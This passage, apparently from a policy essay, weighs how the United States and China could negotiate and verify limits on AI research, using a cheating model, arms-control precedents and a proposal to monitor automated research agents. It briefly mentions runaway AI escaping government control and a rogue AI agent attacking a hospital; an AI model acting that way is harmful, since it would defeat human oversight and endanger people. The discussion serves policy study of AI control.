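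The argument about access is strong for small experiments but weaker for large training runs, which depend on scarce chips much as nuclear bombs depend on uranium. The claim that safety agreements will never bind "illiberal nations" is too sweeping. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched.

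### What each side stands to lose

If Washington and Beijing each believe that the winner of the AI race will take everything, the best choice for each is to continue its research in secret, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up racing although both would prefer a mutual halt.

A government's incentives change if it thinks a breakthrough could also escape its own control. Cheating would then endanger the cheater, and each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Beijing has shown signs of this fear. In September, the head of China's intelligence service warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. But Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be a "huge leap" to infer that Beijing wants a negotiated solution.

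Experts also disagree about how far China is behind the United States, how Chinese leaders see the gap, and how it affects their willingness to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has become more open to an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Remler doubts that China would negotiate from a perceived disadvantage.

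Under a research ban, the United States would lose new methods that help it stay ahead, and China would lose its best chance of overtaking a rival with far more chips. China could reasonably ask for access to chips in return, but Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older ones and would accept selling none.

A simple model shows when cheating pays. Suppose an agreement is worth *v* a year to a government while it lasts, cheating adds *g* a year, and the other side discovers the cheating with probability *p* each year and then ends the agreement. The government values next year's benefits at a fraction *δ* of this year's, and that fraction is lower if it expects the agreement to collapse anyway. It does better by complying when:

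*g* / *v* < *δp* / (1 − *δ*)

The discussion of undeclared research used two invented programmes, a large state project with a 98% chance that somebody reports it in a year and a team of six with a 1% chance. If *δ* is 0.9, the large project is worthwhile only if it adds almost nine times the agreement's yearly value. The small one is worthwhile if it adds more than 9% of that value. If both governments expect the agreement to fail soon and *δ* drops to 0.5, the thresholds fall to 98% and 1% of the agreement's yearly value.

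Nobody can measure *v* or *g*, and a government that expects a decisive victory would consider *g* very high. Still, the model shows why distrust is self-reinforcing. A government that thinks the agreement won't last has less to lose by cheating, even before it suspects the other side of cheating.

### Adding commitments in stages

The two governments could begin with easy promises and add harder ones as trust grows. They could start with incident reports, go on to inspections of large data centres, then limit the methods used in large training runs, and only later restrict smaller experiments. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

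Staging an agreement lets officials learn how to handle each other's secrets before much is at stake. But good behaviour in the early stages is weak evidence of how a government will behave when it has more to lose. Both governments want to hear about a rogue AI agent attacking a hospital, so exchanging such reports would reveal little about whether either would give up a promising algorithm. The 2024 agreement on nuclear command had no immediate successor because the next administration had other priorities.

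Each stage would therefore work better with a deadline and a test for moving to the next. The parties might agree, for example, to inspect ten large data centres within a year and to start restricting methods only if the inspectors had obtained the records they asked for. If a party refused to cooperate, the missed deadline would at least make that visible.

### Reciprocal inspection

Rival states have accepted each other's inspectors before. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could examine what left the plants to check for banned missiles, but they had no right to read the designers' notebooks.

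Inspecting large training runs would be the nearest equivalent, but it would be more intrusive because inspectors would need to examine the code as well as the machines. American companies would risk more because they have more unpublished methods to lose. The White House has already accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. Software that reports only violations would reduce the risk but not remove it.

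If China declared all its chips, the list might include hundreds of thousands that were smuggled in despite US export controls, and their owners could face American penalties. This gives China a strong reason to leave those chips off the list, though they are the ones inspectors most need to find. The parties could solve this with an amnesty for declared chips, but American politicians would hate it.

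### Short renewable terms

A state that would never sign a permanent ban may sign a two-year pause. Short terms also let the parties correct a bad definition. The United States and China already use short-term agreements on trade, and their current truce runs until 10 January 2027.

However, a known end date weakens the reason to comply. In the last year of a fixed term, a state has no future benefit to protect, so *δ* is effectively zero and even a small gain is reason enough to cheat.

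Automatic renewal would help. The agreement could continue unless a party gave a year's notice, with inspections throughout. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years with a single possible extension of five. The parties used the extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation two years later, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Automatic renewal can't save an agreement that one party no longer wants, but New START's terms allowed no second extension even if both parties had wanted one.

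### What to do about a suspected breach

A suspicion of cheating should not end an agreement automatically. If an honest state has a 10% chance of showing each of eight warning signs in a given year, the chance that two honest states both show none is only 19%, so an agreement that ended at the first sign would probably not last a year.

The United States handled a suspected breach of the ABM Treaty more patiently. In 1983 its satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American officials complained for six years but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Waiting did the United States little harm because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no protection. Six years of hidden algorithmic research might give a state a much larger advantage, and the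 knowledge its scientists gained couldn't be dismantled like a radar.

An AI agreement could set out in advance the steps for handling a suspected violation: a confidential question within days, then a request for records, then a visit, then penalties. Early penalties should be ones a government can undo, such as tariffs, a halt in chip sales or extra inspections. Resuming forbidden research is a poor first response because the new methods will still exist if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

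Large penalties do little to deter cheating when detection is rare. In the model above, if a government caught cheating also faced a penalty worth ten years of the agreement's benefits, the small team would still be worthwhile if it added more than 18% to the yearly value, up from 9%. Raising the chance of discovery from 1% to 2% would have the same effect. The United States and China would also have to impose the penalties on each other, since no third party is strong enough to do so, and a threatened penalty is less credible if it would also hurt the country imposing it.

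### Starting with automated research

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, wants the first agreement to cover recursive self-improvement. He argues that the United States and China should monitor each other to make sure neither pursues it. This is a sensible place to look for common ground because both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI, and because AI agents in a declared laboratory are easier to monitor than human scientists.

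American companies lead in this work, so they would have to give up more of what they do today than Chinese companies would. Chinese diplomats say their country is mainly interested in applying AI across the economy. If that is true, it would lose little from a limit. If it isn't, the United States would be stopping its own agents while Chinese ones carried on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the American suspicion as "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere", but most insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted believed China's stated priorities were real.

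A pause in automated research would also be easy to reverse. A laboratory needs months to replace a team of scientists it has dismissed, but it can restart 30,000 agents in an afternoon. The incentive to restart them would grow as models improved, so a limit would need continuous monitoring from the start.

Governments could prepare that monitoring before they agree on any limit. Each could pass a law requiring its large laboratories to keep tamper-evident records of what their research agents do and how much computing they use. A company would lose little by complying, and its government could repeal the law if talks failed. Negotiators could base a proposed ceiling on a year or two of these records, though each side would still need a way to check that the other's were complete.
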